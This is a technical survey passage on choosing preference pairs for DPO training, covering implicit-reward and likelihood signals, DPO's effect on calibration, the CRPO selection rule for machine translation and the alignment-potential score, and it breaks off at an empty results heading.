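The implicit reward removes much of the length effect, because a long response has a low total log-likelihood under both the policy and the reference policy. But it measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how probable the response is now. For example, suppose the chosen and rejected responses are each 100 tokens long, and training raises the chosen one's average log-likelihood per token from −0.9 to −0.8 and lowers the rejected one's from −0.5 to −0.6. The log-ratio margin is then +20 in favor of the chosen response, but the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected one.

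Meng and colleagues found that a DPO-trained model gave the chosen response a lower average log-likelihood than the rejected one in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs it ranked correctly by implicit reward.

The policy and the reference policy are identical before DPO training, so every implicit reward is zero and sorting pairs by this signal amounts to random selection. Muldrew and colleagues saw this in their experiments. After the first 128 labels, choosing pairs by the implicit reward gap gave win rates of 68% on film reviews and 52% on Reddit summaries, compared with 67% and 51% for random choice.

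A signal without a reference policy, such as either log-likelihood, avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues point out that SimPO's reward can be seen as a length-normalised implicit reward with a uniform reference model, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. This model adds the same constant to every response's average log-probability, log V, which cancels in the margin. The signal is informative from the start because the policy already differs from a uniform model.

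The other way is to take implicit rewards from a selector model that has already had some DPO training. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, then compared it with the same model before training to get an implicit reward margin for every pair in the dataset. They used the selected pairs to train other models with up to 14 billion parameters.

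Using a separate model to select pairs takes little compute, but the margins describe that model rather than the one that will be trained on the pairs. Gao and colleagues tested this substitution by training a 7B model on examples ordered by their difficulty for 3B models. The ordering helped, though slightly less than ordering the examples by their difficulty for the 7B model itself.

### Held-out loss and entropy

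For a single model, the DPO loss and the implicit reward margin rank pairs identically. The held-out loss adds the requirement that the model scoring a pair was not trained on it. Training on a pair moves the model towards its label, so even a wrongly labelled pair can look easy afterwards. Gao and colleagues therefore score each pair only with models trained on the other half of the data.

They use the loss as a substitute for the *learned step*, the point in training after which a model's margin on a held-out pair stays above a fixed threshold, because computing the learned step requires evaluating the model after every update. Across four models, the average loss and the average learned step had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. Models of 2 to 9 billion parameters also learned 300 test pairs in a similar order despite different training samples, which helps explain why one model can select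 pairs for another.

Holding pairs out does not help to tell a mistaken model from a mistaken label, since either can produce a high loss.

The entropy estimate needs no label or pair. Muldrew and colleagues sample eight responses to a prompt, sum the token log-probabilities of each, average the eight totals and reverse the sign. A high value means that the policy spreads its probability over many responses. But because the totals are sums, prompts that call for long answers score high whether or not the policy is uncertain. A policy that gives equal probability to 50 one-token city names has an entropy of log 50, or 3.9. If it writes routine 200-token letters with the earlier example's average log-probability of −0.22 per token, the estimate is 44.6. The estimate also rises when the same correct answer can be phrased in many ways.

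### Policy margins and reward margins barely agree

Deng and colleagues plotted margins from different models against each other for the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. Implicit reward margins from the 1B and 3B Llama-3.2 models correlated strongly, but the 3B model's margins correlated only weakly with those from Skywork, a separate 8B reward model. Pairs with a large positive margin from either the 3B model or Skywork had margins anywhere from strongly positive to strongly negative from the other. The researchers found the same pattern on other datasets.

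The two margins are only weakly correlated, so each contains information the other lacks, though some of it may be noise. Suppose both margins measure the true difference in quality with independent errors. Their correlation with each other is then the product of their correlations with the truth. A correlation of 0.1 could come from two poor margins, each correlated at 0.32 with the truth, or from a good one and a nearly useless one (0.9 and 0.11). Averaging the standardised margins raises the correlation with the truth from 0.32 to 0.43 in the first case, but in the second it gives 0.68, which is lower than the better margin's 0.9.

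So the plots are a good reason to try combining the two signals, but they don't show which one to trust when they conflict. The close agreement between the 1B and 3B models doesn't show this either, since two models from the same family can make the same mistakes.

Whether the reward margin or the policy margin selects better pairs seems to depend on the dataset. For each measure, Deng and colleagues trained a 3B model on the 2,000 pairs with the largest positive margins, excluding extreme outliers. On Reddit summaries, the win rate was 66% with selection by reward margin, 47% with random selection and 31% with selection by policy margin. On Anthropic's HH dialogues the order reversed, with 82% for the reward margin, 84% for random selection and 92% for the policy margin. They suggest that the HH preferences were out of distribution for the reward model.

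### Confidence in a preference and confidence in an answer

All these margins concern which of two responses is better. When the DPO-trained model's predicted preference probability is near 0 or 1, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) treats the model as highly confident about which response a person would prefer and trains on the model's own label for that pair.

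Confidence that one response is better than another is different from confidence that either is correct. Asked for 17 × 24, a policy may assign a probability near 1 to 398 being a better answer than 12, although both are wrong. It may also assign a high probability to each of two answers being correct, but a probability near 0.5 to a judge preferring the first over the second.

Most research on overconfidence in language models concerns the correctness of their answers. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

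### What DPO does to calibration

Xie, Liu and Yao reported in *Know When You're Wrong* (March 2026) that DPO makes a model's confidence less reliable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 35,000 examples from seven benchmarks in three ways: supervised fine-tuning (imitating correct answers), GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) and DPO. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the model's answer relative to the other options. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

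| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO did much worse than supervised fine-tuning on the same data, on both AUROC and calibration error. Compared with the starting model, DPO worsened AUROC but improved calibration error. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because calibration error also improved on both trivia tasks, where accuracy dropped slightly.

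The fall in AUROC comes almost entirely from the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks hardly changed. The preference pairs were also unusual. For mathematics and trivia questions, the rejected response was an empty string, which trains a model to answer but not to tell good answers from bad ones. For the other tasks, it was a randomly chosen wrong label. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so it was overconfident before DPO began. The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO doesn't correct overconfidence, but weaker evidence that DPO causes it.

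Other results on how DPO affects calibration are also mixed. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on multiple-choice questions for three DPO-trained models, but they picked models that were known to be poorly calibrated. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards, but it also made fewer errors, and the remaining ones may have been harder to spot. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that average calibration error fell from 0.112 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.101 after DPO, although its confidence values come partly from a verifier and a judge.

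DPO could plausibly make a policy overconfident. If 60% of people prefer one response but the dataset records a single judgment, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy's preference moves past 60% towards certainty. Xiao, Hou and colleagues call this *preference collapse* and argue that it also affects multiple-choice answers. *MaPPO* (2025) reviews a related problem, in which DPO often lowers the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses and moves the lost probability to whichever response the model already favoured most. Plain log-likelihoods from a DPO-trained policy may therefore be unreliable evidence of which responses it has learned to prefer.

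### Reusing a trained policy as a selector

If overconfidence only multiplies every policy margin by the same factor, it doesn't affect a selector that ranks pairs by policy margin alone. Doubling every margin leaves the ranking unchanged, so a rule that keeps the top 40% selects the same pairs. But doubling can change the ranking when a rule combines the policy margin with a reward margin. Suppose the rule scores each pair by subtracting its policy margin from its reward margin. Pair A, with a reward margin of 3 and a policy margin of 1, scores 2.0, and pair B, with margins of 2 and 0.2, scores 1.8, so A ranks higher. If the policy margins double, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.6, so B ranks higher.

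Fixed thresholds are also fragile. Xie and colleagues had models look up information only when their confidence fell below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate from 25% to 31% for the overconfident starting model, but from 1.6% to 83.5% after supervised fine-tuning. A selector with preference probabilities as extreme as the starting model's confidence would find few undecided pairs at any reasonable threshold.

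These calibration studies mostly measure confidence in answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preference margins. A more direct test would be to group held-out pairs by the selector's predicted preference probability and check how often reliable labels agree with the prediction in each group. The half-and-half splits that Gao and colleagues use already provide the predictions, but the test would need labels more reliable than those used for training.

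## CRPO: reward difference and policy likelihood in machine translation

Confidence-reward driven preference optimization (CRPO) combines the reward margin with the difference between the policy's total log-likelihoods for the two translations. Cui and colleagues, from Amazon Prime Video and Rutgers University, posted the method in January 2025 and published it in a companion volume of the ACL conference that July. Despite its name, CRPO is a selection rule and does not change the training loss. It selects pairs that have a wide reward margin but that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

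The method comes with two scores. CR+ adds a reward term to a likelihood term, and CR× multiplies them.

### CR+ and the expected change in loss

CR+ is meant to estimate how much the DPO loss on a pair will fall during training. That loss is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the pair's log-ratio margin. Every pair starts at Δ = 0 and so has the same initial loss, which means the loss falls most for the pairs whose Δ ends up largest. Cui and colleagues therefore first drop the logarithm, σ and β and work with Δ itself, which leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged.

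If π_end is the policy after training, then

Δ = [log π_end(y⁺|x) − log π_end(y⁻|x)] + [log π_ref(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)].

One can compute the second bracket before training starts, but the first requires a guess about π_end. An obvious guess is π*, the exact solution of the reward-maximization problem behind DPO. Since log π* equals log π_ref plus R/β minus a constant, the likelihoods under π_ref cancel:

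Δ = [R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)] / β.

This is just the reward margin, which RS-DPO already uses. So if training reached DPO's theoretical optimum, the policy's starting likelihoods would not affect how far the loss falls.

Cui and colleagues make a different guess, that the trained policy's probabilities depend on reward alone:

π_end(y|x) = exp(K · R(x, y)) / Z_R(x).

Z_R(x) makes the probabilities add up to one and cancels when one response is compared with another. K is a constant that expresses how far one trusts the reward model (the published version calls it φ). Substituting this into the formula for Δ gives

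CR+ = K · [R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)] + [log π_ref(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)].

The likelihood term comes only from this second guess. The argument for it is that translation quality is what matters in use, so a trained policy should give better translations higher probabilities. That describes a desirable policy, but DPO may not produce it. The assumed policy solves the same reward-maximization problem with a uniform reference policy and β = 1/K. The experiments use K = 50, which gives β = 0.02, but the training uses the real reference policy and β = 0.1.

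The two guesses can give very different values of Δ. Suppose a pair has a reward margin of 0.37, and the log-likelihood is −14 for the chosen translation and −10 for the rejected one. Under π*, Δ would be 3.7, which leaves the rejected translation slightly more likely. Under the reward-only policy, Δ would be 22.5. Neither value forecasts the effect of training, because DPO does not use the size of the reward margin. CR+ is best treated as a reasonable scoring rule that has to be tested in experiments.

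### CR× and the current loss

CR× starts from the loss a pair has now. Since the DPO loss can't yet tell pairs apart, Cui and colleagues substitute the loss from contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a variant of DPO with a uniform reference policy:

−log σ(β log π(y⁺|x) − β log π(y⁻|x)).

This loss differs between pairs from the start and is highest when the policy strongly favours the rejected response. CRPO again keeps only the part inside σ and drops β. For two responses in either order, that part is the difference in their log-likelihoods, multiplied by +1 if the first response has the higher reward and −1 if it has the lower.

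The next step replaces this ±1 with the reward margin itself. Cui and colleagues give two reasons: reward models make errors, so a tiny margin shouldn't count as a definite preference, and it makes little sense to force the policy to separate two translations of nearly equal quality. Their reward scores run from 0 to 1, so the margin does too. Reversing the sign, so that a high score means a high loss, gives

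CR× = [R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)] · [log π_ref(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)].

The reasons support giving wider margins more weight, but not a linear weight in particular. They would equally support using the square of the margin, for example. CR× also measures a loss that the main experiments don't train on.

In both scores, the likelihood bracket is the policy margin with its sign reversed. CR+ subtracts the policy margin from K times the reward margin, and CR× is the negative of the product of the two margins. If the policy gives both translations the same likelihood, CR× is zero however wide the reward margin, while CR+ can still be high. CR+ can be high even for a pair that the policy already ranks correctly.

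CR+ also needs a value for K. At K = 50, a difference of 0.1 in reward counts as much as a difference of 5 in log-likelihood. Cui and colleagues chose K so that typical reward and likelihood terms would contribute about equally, and used the same value for all languages and both models. But differences in total log-likelihood tend to grow with sentence length, so the likelihood term often counts for more in long sentences. CR× avoids this problem because doubling every likelihood difference in a pool doubles every score and leaves the ranking the same.

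### The selection algorithm

For each source sentence, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample 64 translations from the reference policy.
2. Compute each translation's reward and log-likelihood.
3. Take the translation with the highest reward as the chosen response.
4. Discard every candidate that the policy considers less likely than the chosen one.
5. Compute CR+ or CR× for the chosen response against each remaining candidate, and keep the pair with the highest score.

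Fixing the chosen response reduces the number of comparisons from 2,016 to 63. It also makes CR+ easier to interpret, because the chosen response's reward and likelihood are the same in all 63 comparisons. The algorithm therefore selects as the rejected response the candidate with the highest value of log π_ref(y⁻|x) − K · R(x, y⁻), which is a poor translation that the policy is fairly likely to write.

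Each sentence yields at most one pair. It yields none if the translation with the highest reward is also the most likely one in the pool, because step 4 then removes all the others.

For step 4, the paper's text describes filtering out pairs with a negative score, but its pseudocode compares likelihoods, as above. The two filters are equivalent for CR×, because the reward margin is never negative, but they can differ for CR+. A large reward margin can keep the CR+ score positive even when the policy already finds the chosen translation more likely. Cui and colleagues seem to have used the likelihood filter, because they say that their plots of the selected data contain only pairs in which the rejected translation is more likely.

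Two other details in the pseudocode could cause problems in a reimplementation. It compares raw probabilities and adds a small constant ε, whose value the paper doesn't give. A translation with a log-likelihood of −14 has a probability of about 0.0000008, so any larger ε would switch the filter off for that sentence. The pseudocode also never updates the best score found so far, so code that followed it literally would keep the last candidate with a positive score instead of the best one.

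### Five candidate translations

Suppose the pool contains five translations instead of 64. All the numbers are invented. Translation A is the chosen response because it has the highest reward, 0.92. Its log-likelihood is −14. The table compares it with the others, using K = 50 for CR+.

| Rejected candidate | Reward | Log-likelihood | Reward margin | Policy margin | CR+ | CR× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
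| B | 0.88 | −9 | 0.04 | −5 | 7.0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.80 | −8 | 0.12 | −6 | 12.0 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.55 | −10 | 0.37 | −4 | 22.5 | 1.48 |
| E | 0.30 | −22 | 0.62 | +8 | 23.0 | −4.96 |

Best-versus-worst pairing picks A and E, which the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. CR× picks A and D. CR+ scores A–E slightly higher than A–D, so it picks A and D only because the likelihood filter has removed E. If K were below 48, CR+ would pick D even without the filter, and if K were below 8, it would pick C instead.

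The argument for choosing D over E is that the policy hardly ever generates E. D is e¹², or about 160,000, times as likely, so making D less probable should change the policy's behaviour much more than making E less probable. Beam search, which Cui and colleagues use to produce the final translations, strengthens this argument because it looks for a translation with a high likelihood. Before training, it would be more likely to return something like C, B or D than A.

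DPO itself gives A–D and A–E the same starting weight of 0.50, so it doesn't treat A–D as the harder pair. The policy starts to favour A over D when Δ reaches 4, but the weight is still 0.40, so training continues to increase A's likelihood relative to D's.

### Experiments on two translation models

Cui and colleagues tested CRPO on two translation models with different architectures. ALMA-7B is a decoder-only language model built on Llama 2. NLLB-1.3B, from Meta's No Language Left Behind project, covers about 200 languages and uses a separate encoder to read the source sentence.

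The experiments cover ten translation directions, between English and each of Chinese, German, Czech, Icelandic and Russian. The training data has 24,314 source sentences, which makes 1,556,096 candidates at 64 samples each. The paper gives a total of 784,640, exactly the number for the Chinese and German directions alone.

The reward is the average score from two neural metrics, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL, which are 3.5-billion-parameter models trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Training uses DPO with β = 0.1 plus a term, −log π(y⁺|x), that trains the policy to imitate the chosen translation. Training updates only small adapter matrices, with about 7.7 million parameters for ALMA and 27.7 million for NLLB. The test set has 17,471 sentences.

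The baselines are imitation of the best candidate, RSO, RS-DPO, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection and the Triplet dataset, an existing collection of preference pairs built from translations by GPT-4, human translators and the policy. The table shows results averaged over the ten directions on COMET-22 and BLEURT, two metrics that were not part of the reward.

| Selection rule | ALMA, COMET-22 | ALMA, BLEURT | NLLB, COMET-22 | NLLB, BLEURT |
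|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.8559 | – | 0.8362 | – |
| RS-DPO | 0.8547, 0.8553 | 0.7401, 0.7404 | 0.8406 | 0.7154, 0.7158 |
| Triplet dataset | 0.8581 | 0.7444 | 0.8465 | 0.7212 |
| MBR, best against worst | 0.8589 | 0.7463 | 0.8447 | 0.7281 |
| RSO | 0.8598 | 0.7451 | 0.8466 | 0.7305 |
| CRPO with CR× | 0.8612 | 0.7490 | 0.8467 | 0.7314 |
| CRPO with CR+ | 0.8618 | 0.7497 | 0.8469 | 0.7317 |

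(Where RS-DPO has two scores, they come from two thresholds.)

CR+ ranks first in every column and CR× ranks second. On COMET-22, CR+ leads RSO, the strongest baseline, by 0.0020 with ALMA and by 0.0003 with NLLB.

RS-DPO is a weak baseline here, and on ALMA it did slightly worse than no preference training. Its thresholds required a reward margin of at least 0.5, or 0.82 for NLLB, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs that far apart mostly contrast a good translation with a broken one. Cui and colleagues didn't report results for lower thresholds, so we can infer little about how a well-tuned RS-DPO would do. RSO and simple best-versus-worst pairing are fairer baselines.

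The selected pairs also helped with a different loss. When Cui and colleagues trained ALMA with CPO instead of DPO, CR+ scored 0.8607 on COMET-22, compared with 0.8587 for the Triplet dataset. Adding the Triplet translations to the candidate pool and training with DPO raised CR+ from 0.8618 to 0.8622 and CR× from 0.8612 to 0.8626. These gains are a little surprising for being so small, since the extra translations came from stronger sources.

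### Reward only and likelihood only

The ablations, all on ALMA, show what happens without one of the two signals.

| Selection rule | Pair in the example | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| CR+ | A over D | 0.8618 |
| Reward only: highest against lowest reward | A over E | 0.8594 |
| Likelihood only: the most strongly contradicted pair | A over C | 0.8592 |
| Most likely against least likely, labelled by reward | C over E | 0.8508 |

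Either signal alone improved on the untrained model's score of 0.8559, and combining them nearly doubled the gain. The order is the same on CometKiwi-22, another metric outside the reward, with 0.8218 for CR+, 0.8194 for reward only and 0.8178 for likelihood only. These results are the best evidence for CRPO because all three versions use the same policy, candidates and reward models.

The last rule in the table is the only one that made the model worse. It selects pairs with a large gap in likelihood, regardless of which translation is more likely. Rewards and likelihoods were correlated in ALMA's pools, so the more likely translation was probably the better one in most of these pairs, as in the example. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the chosen translation has the highest reward, and either change could explain the drop.

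The paper omits a useful ablation, which would keep the likelihood filter but rank the remaining candidates by reward alone. This much simpler rule uses the best translation as chosen and, as rejected, the worst one to which the policy assigns a higher likelihood than the chosen one. In the example it also selects A and D, so the paper doesn't show whether the CR+ formula adds anything to it.

### The size of the lead

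Differences in the third decimal place are hard to interpret without an outside standard. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compares metric scores with human judgments for 6,530 pairs of translation systems and estimates how often people agree with a metric about which system is better at a given score gap. When COMET-22 scores are multiplied by 100, a gap of 0.03 corresponds to 50% agreement, 0.18 to 60%, 0.26 to 65%, 0.56 to 80% and 0.94 to 90%.

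| Lead of CR+ | COMET-22 × 100 | Estimated human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA, over no preference training | 0.59 | 80–85% |
| ALMA, over reward only | 0.24 | 60–65% |
| ALMA, over RSO | 0.20 | 60–65% |
| NLLB, over no preference training | 1.07 | 90–95% |
| NLLB, over RSO | 0.03 | 50% |

So preference training with CRPO probably improves both models. There is modest evidence that it beats the best alternative on ALMA, and almost none on NLLB. These percentages are rough guides, partly because Kocmi and colleagues estimated them from comparisons within single language pairs, not from averages over ten translation directions.

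*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) warns that one outlying direction can distort such averages and lead to a false claim. CR+ beat RSO on COMET-22 in nine of the ten directions for ALMA, so that isn't quite what happened here, but the gains are very uneven. The average lead was 0.34 points on the 100-point scale when translating out of English, with 0.62 for Icelandic, and 0.06 when translating into English. Cui and colleagues don't discuss why, though one possible reason is that ALMA's English output leaves fewer likely mistakes to correct.

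The published version adds a significance test, a paired bootstrap that repeatedly draws half of the test sentences and counts how often CRPO stays ahead. On ALMA, every comparison with RSO, RS-DPO and the Triplet dataset gave a p-value of 0.001 or less. On NLLB, the p-values against RSO ranged from 0.000 to 0.035. (The paper describes the 95% level as p ≤ 0.005, presumably a misprint for 0.05.)

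These p-values show that the choice of test sentences is unlikely to explain the differences, but not that the differences are large enough to notice. Kocmi and colleagues point out that p-values fall as a test set grows, even if the gap between the systems stays the same, and 17,471 sentences is a large test set. On NLLB, CR× leads RSO by 0.0001 on COMET-22, with a reported p-value of 0.000. On XCOMET, CR× has a lower average than RSO (0.9063 against 0.9066), yet the paper reports a test result in favor of CR×, with p = 0.016. Pooling all the sentences instead of averaging over directions could produce this conflict if the test sets differ in size, but the paper doesn't comment on it.

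The bootstrap also doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the models were trained again, and Cui and colleagues report no spread over random seeds. The two RS-DPO runs on ALMA, which used similar thresholds, differ by 0.06 points. If that difference is typical of the variation between runs, the 0.20-point lead over RSO on ALMA is probably real, but the 0.03-point lead on NLLB could easily reverse.

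### Metrics that resemble the reward

Two of the four main evaluation metrics, XCOMET and CometKiwi-XL, also supplied the reward, so high scores on them mostly show that training worked as intended. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 were not used in the selection, but they belong to the same family.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, which they call metric interference, in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. In one experiment, they trained a small model on data selected by different metrics and tested it from English to Chinese. Selecting with XCOMET gave the highest XCOMET score of the four models, 75.3 against 70.2 for randomly chosen data, but the BLEURT score was slightly lower, 59.1 against 59.7. In another experiment, they used COMET-22 to choose the final output from 20 candidates. COMET-22 rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEURT fell from 72.9 to 72.6, and a metric based on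 matching characters fell from 43.2 to 39.8. They expect interference to be weaker when a metric only influences training, as in CRPO, than when it picks the final output.

BLEURT is the only metric Cui and colleagues report from outside the COMET family, and CRPO leads on it for both models. It isn't fully independent, since Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the BLEURT and COMET scores of individual translations. They warn that optimizing for one metric also inflates scores on related metrics. The result is still more persuasive because the MBR baseline used BLEURT to select its pairs, so any interference on this metric should favour MBR. CR+ beat it by 0.34 points on ALMA and 0.36 on NLLB, again on a 100-point scale.

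RSO, RS-DPO and the reward-only rule all used the same reward models as CRPO, so interference doesn't obviously favour CRPO over them. It could if CRPO were simply better at training the policy to score highly on those models. Human ratings would settle this, but the paper has none. It also doesn't report BLEU or another metric based on matching text, which would have been worth checking given how far BLEU fell in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

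The metrics may also have little room left to measure improvement. On XCOMET, the human reference translations scored 0.9118, below ALMA's 0.9203 before any preference training. CR+ raised ALMA to 0.9311. Some reference translations are poor, so a model may be better than them on average. But when the starting model already outscores the human references, a further increase is weaker evidence of better translation.

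### The claim of data efficiency

Cui and colleagues say in the abstract that CRPO outperforms RS-DPO, RSO and MBR in "both translation accuracy and data efficiency". They don't plot quality against the amount of training data, which would be the natural way to support the claim about data efficiency, or say how many pairs each method selected.

CRPO selects at most one pair per sentence, or 24,314 in total. RSO accepted eight translations per sentence, which would make four pairs if Cui and colleagues paired them off as the original method does. CRPO would then have reached a higher score with at most a quarter as many pairs. However, best-versus-worst pairing also uses one pair per sentence, and on ALMA it scored within 0.04 points of RSO. Most of the saving in training pairs relative to RSO may therefore come from keeping one pair per sentence, whichever signal is used to choose it.

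CRPO doesn't reduce the computation needed to build the dataset. It needs the same 64 translations per sentence as the other methods and the same two reward scores for each. The log-likelihoods add little computation, because the policy already computes token probabilities when it generates the translations.

### Later work in translation

No independent study seems to have compared CRPO with other selection rules in translation. In *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization*, Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on CRPO, train models to control the formality or grammatical gender of a translation. They cite CRPO's combination of quality and confidence as a precedent, but their own rule doesn't use likelihoods. They sample several translations, keep those that have the right attribute and a higher quality score than the rejected translation,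 and use the highest-scoring one as the chosen response.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M2PO*, do use the policy's likelihood, but with the opposite sign. In their method a high likelihood raises a candidate's rank, which makes it more likely to end up as a chosen response. They standardise the reward and the average log-likelihood within each pool and rank candidates by

(1 − α) · reward + α · average log-likelihood,

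with α rising from 0.1 to 0.9 during training. The reward is a quality score multiplied by a coefficient between 0.1 and 1, which a language model assigns according to how faithfully the translation covers the source. The top candidate then forms a pair with the bottom one, the second with the second from bottom, and so on.

If the five invented translations are equally long, this method ranks A first at α = 0.1 and third at α = 0.5, behind B and C. At α = 0.9, A is fourth, behind D, so the method would train the policy to prefer D to A, the opposite of what CRPO would train it to do.

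Wang and colleagues use likelihood this way because they think it can correct the reward. They measured how much of the source's meaning each translation preserved in a benchmark annotated for omissions and invented content. Among translations that preserved only part of the meaning, the quality metrics no longer tracked faithfulness and often gave high scores to fluent text with something missing. The average log-likelihood under a 9-billion-parameter translation model still rose with faithfulness.

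Setting α to zero, which removes the likelihood term, lowered the model's XCOMET score from 89.67 to 89.24 and its coverage score from 97.87 to 97.06. The likelihood term therefore helped in this experiment too, despite its opposite sign. In a blind evaluation of 450 sentences, experts gave the trained model's translations an average of 4.37 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for the starting model. That evaluation tested the whole method, including the faithfulness coefficient and the use of several pairs per sentence, so the improvement can't be credited to the likelihood term.

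Apart from the sign, the two methods also differ in where their candidates come from. Half of M2PO's came from GPT-4o-mini, while CRPO's main experiments sampled all of them from the policy. CRPO also picks the best translation by reward alone and uses likelihood mainly to find a rejected response, whereas in M2PO likelihood can change which translation counts as better. *M2PO* does not include CRPO among its baselines, so it is unclear which use of likelihood would work better on the same candidates.

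## Alignment potential and BeeS: two other ways to combine the signals

Two selection rules for chat models also combine a reward margin with a policy margin, but they treat contradicted pairs very differently from CRPO. Alignment potential favours pairs with a wide reward margin and a policy margin near zero, while BeeS favours pairs on which both margins clearly agree with the label.

### From DPO's optimum to a score for pairs

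Huang and colleagues published alignment potential at ICML in July 2025. They start from the optimal policy for DPO's objective, whose policy margin equals the reward margin on every pair. If the current policy's margin on a pair is far from the reward margin, the policy can still learn from that pair.

With m_r for the reward margin and m_π for the policy margin, the first version of the score is the distance between them:

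M₁ = |m_r − m_π|.

M₁ is also high when the policy margin is too large. Training on the pair can't correct that, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy margin grows. Huang and colleagues therefore drop the absolute value:

M₊ = m_r − m_π.

If the reward margin is 2, a pair with a policy margin of −1 scores 3 under both versions, but a pair with a policy margin of 5 scores 3 under M₁ and −3 under M₊.

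CRPO's CR+ score has the same form as M₊. Dividing CR+ by its constant K leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the reward margin minus 1/K times the difference in total log-likelihood. M₊ instead subtracts β times the difference in average log-likelihood. So, apart from scaling and length normalisation, Cui and colleagues use a score that Huang and colleagues considered and rejected.

The two derivations also share a weakness. Because DPO's implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, Huang and colleagues use SimPO's reward instead, which amounts to assuming a uniform reference policy. This is consistent with SimPO training, which they use in most experiments, but when they train with DPO, the optimum in the derivation differs from the optimum of the training objective.

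### Why the final score ignores the sign

M₊ is highest when the reward model strongly prefers one response and the policy strongly prefers the other. Either the policy can learn a lot from such a pair or the label is wrong.

The mislabelled pair with a reward margin of 6.2 is an example of the second possibility. The prompt contains a plot summary of the film *Zulu Dawn* and a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, with an instruction to reply "No answer" if the summary doesn't include the term. The summary doesn't include it, but the reward model scored "Impis" at 11.2 and the correct reply at 5.0. An impi is a body of Zulu warriors, which may be why "Impis" scored higher. The policy's implicit rewards were −8.9 for "Impis" and −3.4 for the correct reply, a margin of −5.5. M₊ is therefore 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a rule based on M₊ would almost certainly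 select this pair.

The final score, alignment potential, takes the absolute value of each margin separately:

M_AP = |m_r| − |m_π|.

The mislabelled pair now scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. When a reward model supplies the labels, the reward margin is never negative, so only the second absolute value makes a difference. A policy margin of −5.5 lowers the score as much as one of +5.5.

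The table adds two other examples from the paper. One is a question about whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same thing. The other is an invitation to play a sentence game, which received two almost identical replies.

| Prompt | Reward margin | Policy margin | M₊ | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabasco question | 6.9 | +6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sentence game | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
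| Zulu question | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

A rule based only on wide reward margins would select the Tabasco pair, and one based only on small absolute policy margins would select the sentence-game pair. Alignment potential gives both pairs low scores, because the policy margin is already wide for the first and the reward margin is small for the second.

To check whether the absolute value removes bad labels, Huang and colleagues took the top 10% of pairs under each score and asked GPT-4 to judge a sample of 1,000. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels notably more often for pairs selected by alignment potential than for those selected by M₊. This held for datasets built from Llama responses and for those built from Gemma responses.

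The result suggests that strongly contradicted pairs are mislabelled more often. It doesn't show that training on them produces a worse model, because the paper reports no training run on pairs selected by M₊. Cui and colleagues didn't try the absolute version either, so neither paper tests the choice on which they differ.

Length may also partly explain why the policy appears to identify the better reply. In the Zulu example, the correct reply is two sentences and the wrong one is a single word. In the Tabasco example, the policy strongly favours a reply with an explanation over the single character "1". Longer replies tend to have higher average log-likelihoods, so some of these large margins may reflect length instead of correctness.

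### Setting the weight of the policy margin

Reward scores and log-likelihoods have different scales, so the experiments use a standardised version of alignment potential:

|m_r| / s_r − α · |m_π| / s_π.

Here m_π is the difference in average log-likelihood, and s_r and s_π are the standard deviations of the two absolute margins across the dataset. Huang and colleagues pick α from five values between 0.25 and 5. The rule selects the pairs with the largest reward margins as α approaches zero, and those with m_π closest to zero as α grows very large.

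Huang and colleagues set α to 1 or 2.5 when selecting from existing datasets, to 2.5 or 5 in their main experiments on newly generated data, and to 0.5 in a test of larger datasets. At α = 5, an extra standard deviation of policy margin cancels five standard deviations of reward margin, so the rule comes close to ignoring the reward margin. The score is then no longer a literal distance from the optimum. They list the need to tune this weight as a limitation.

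### Results with alignment potential

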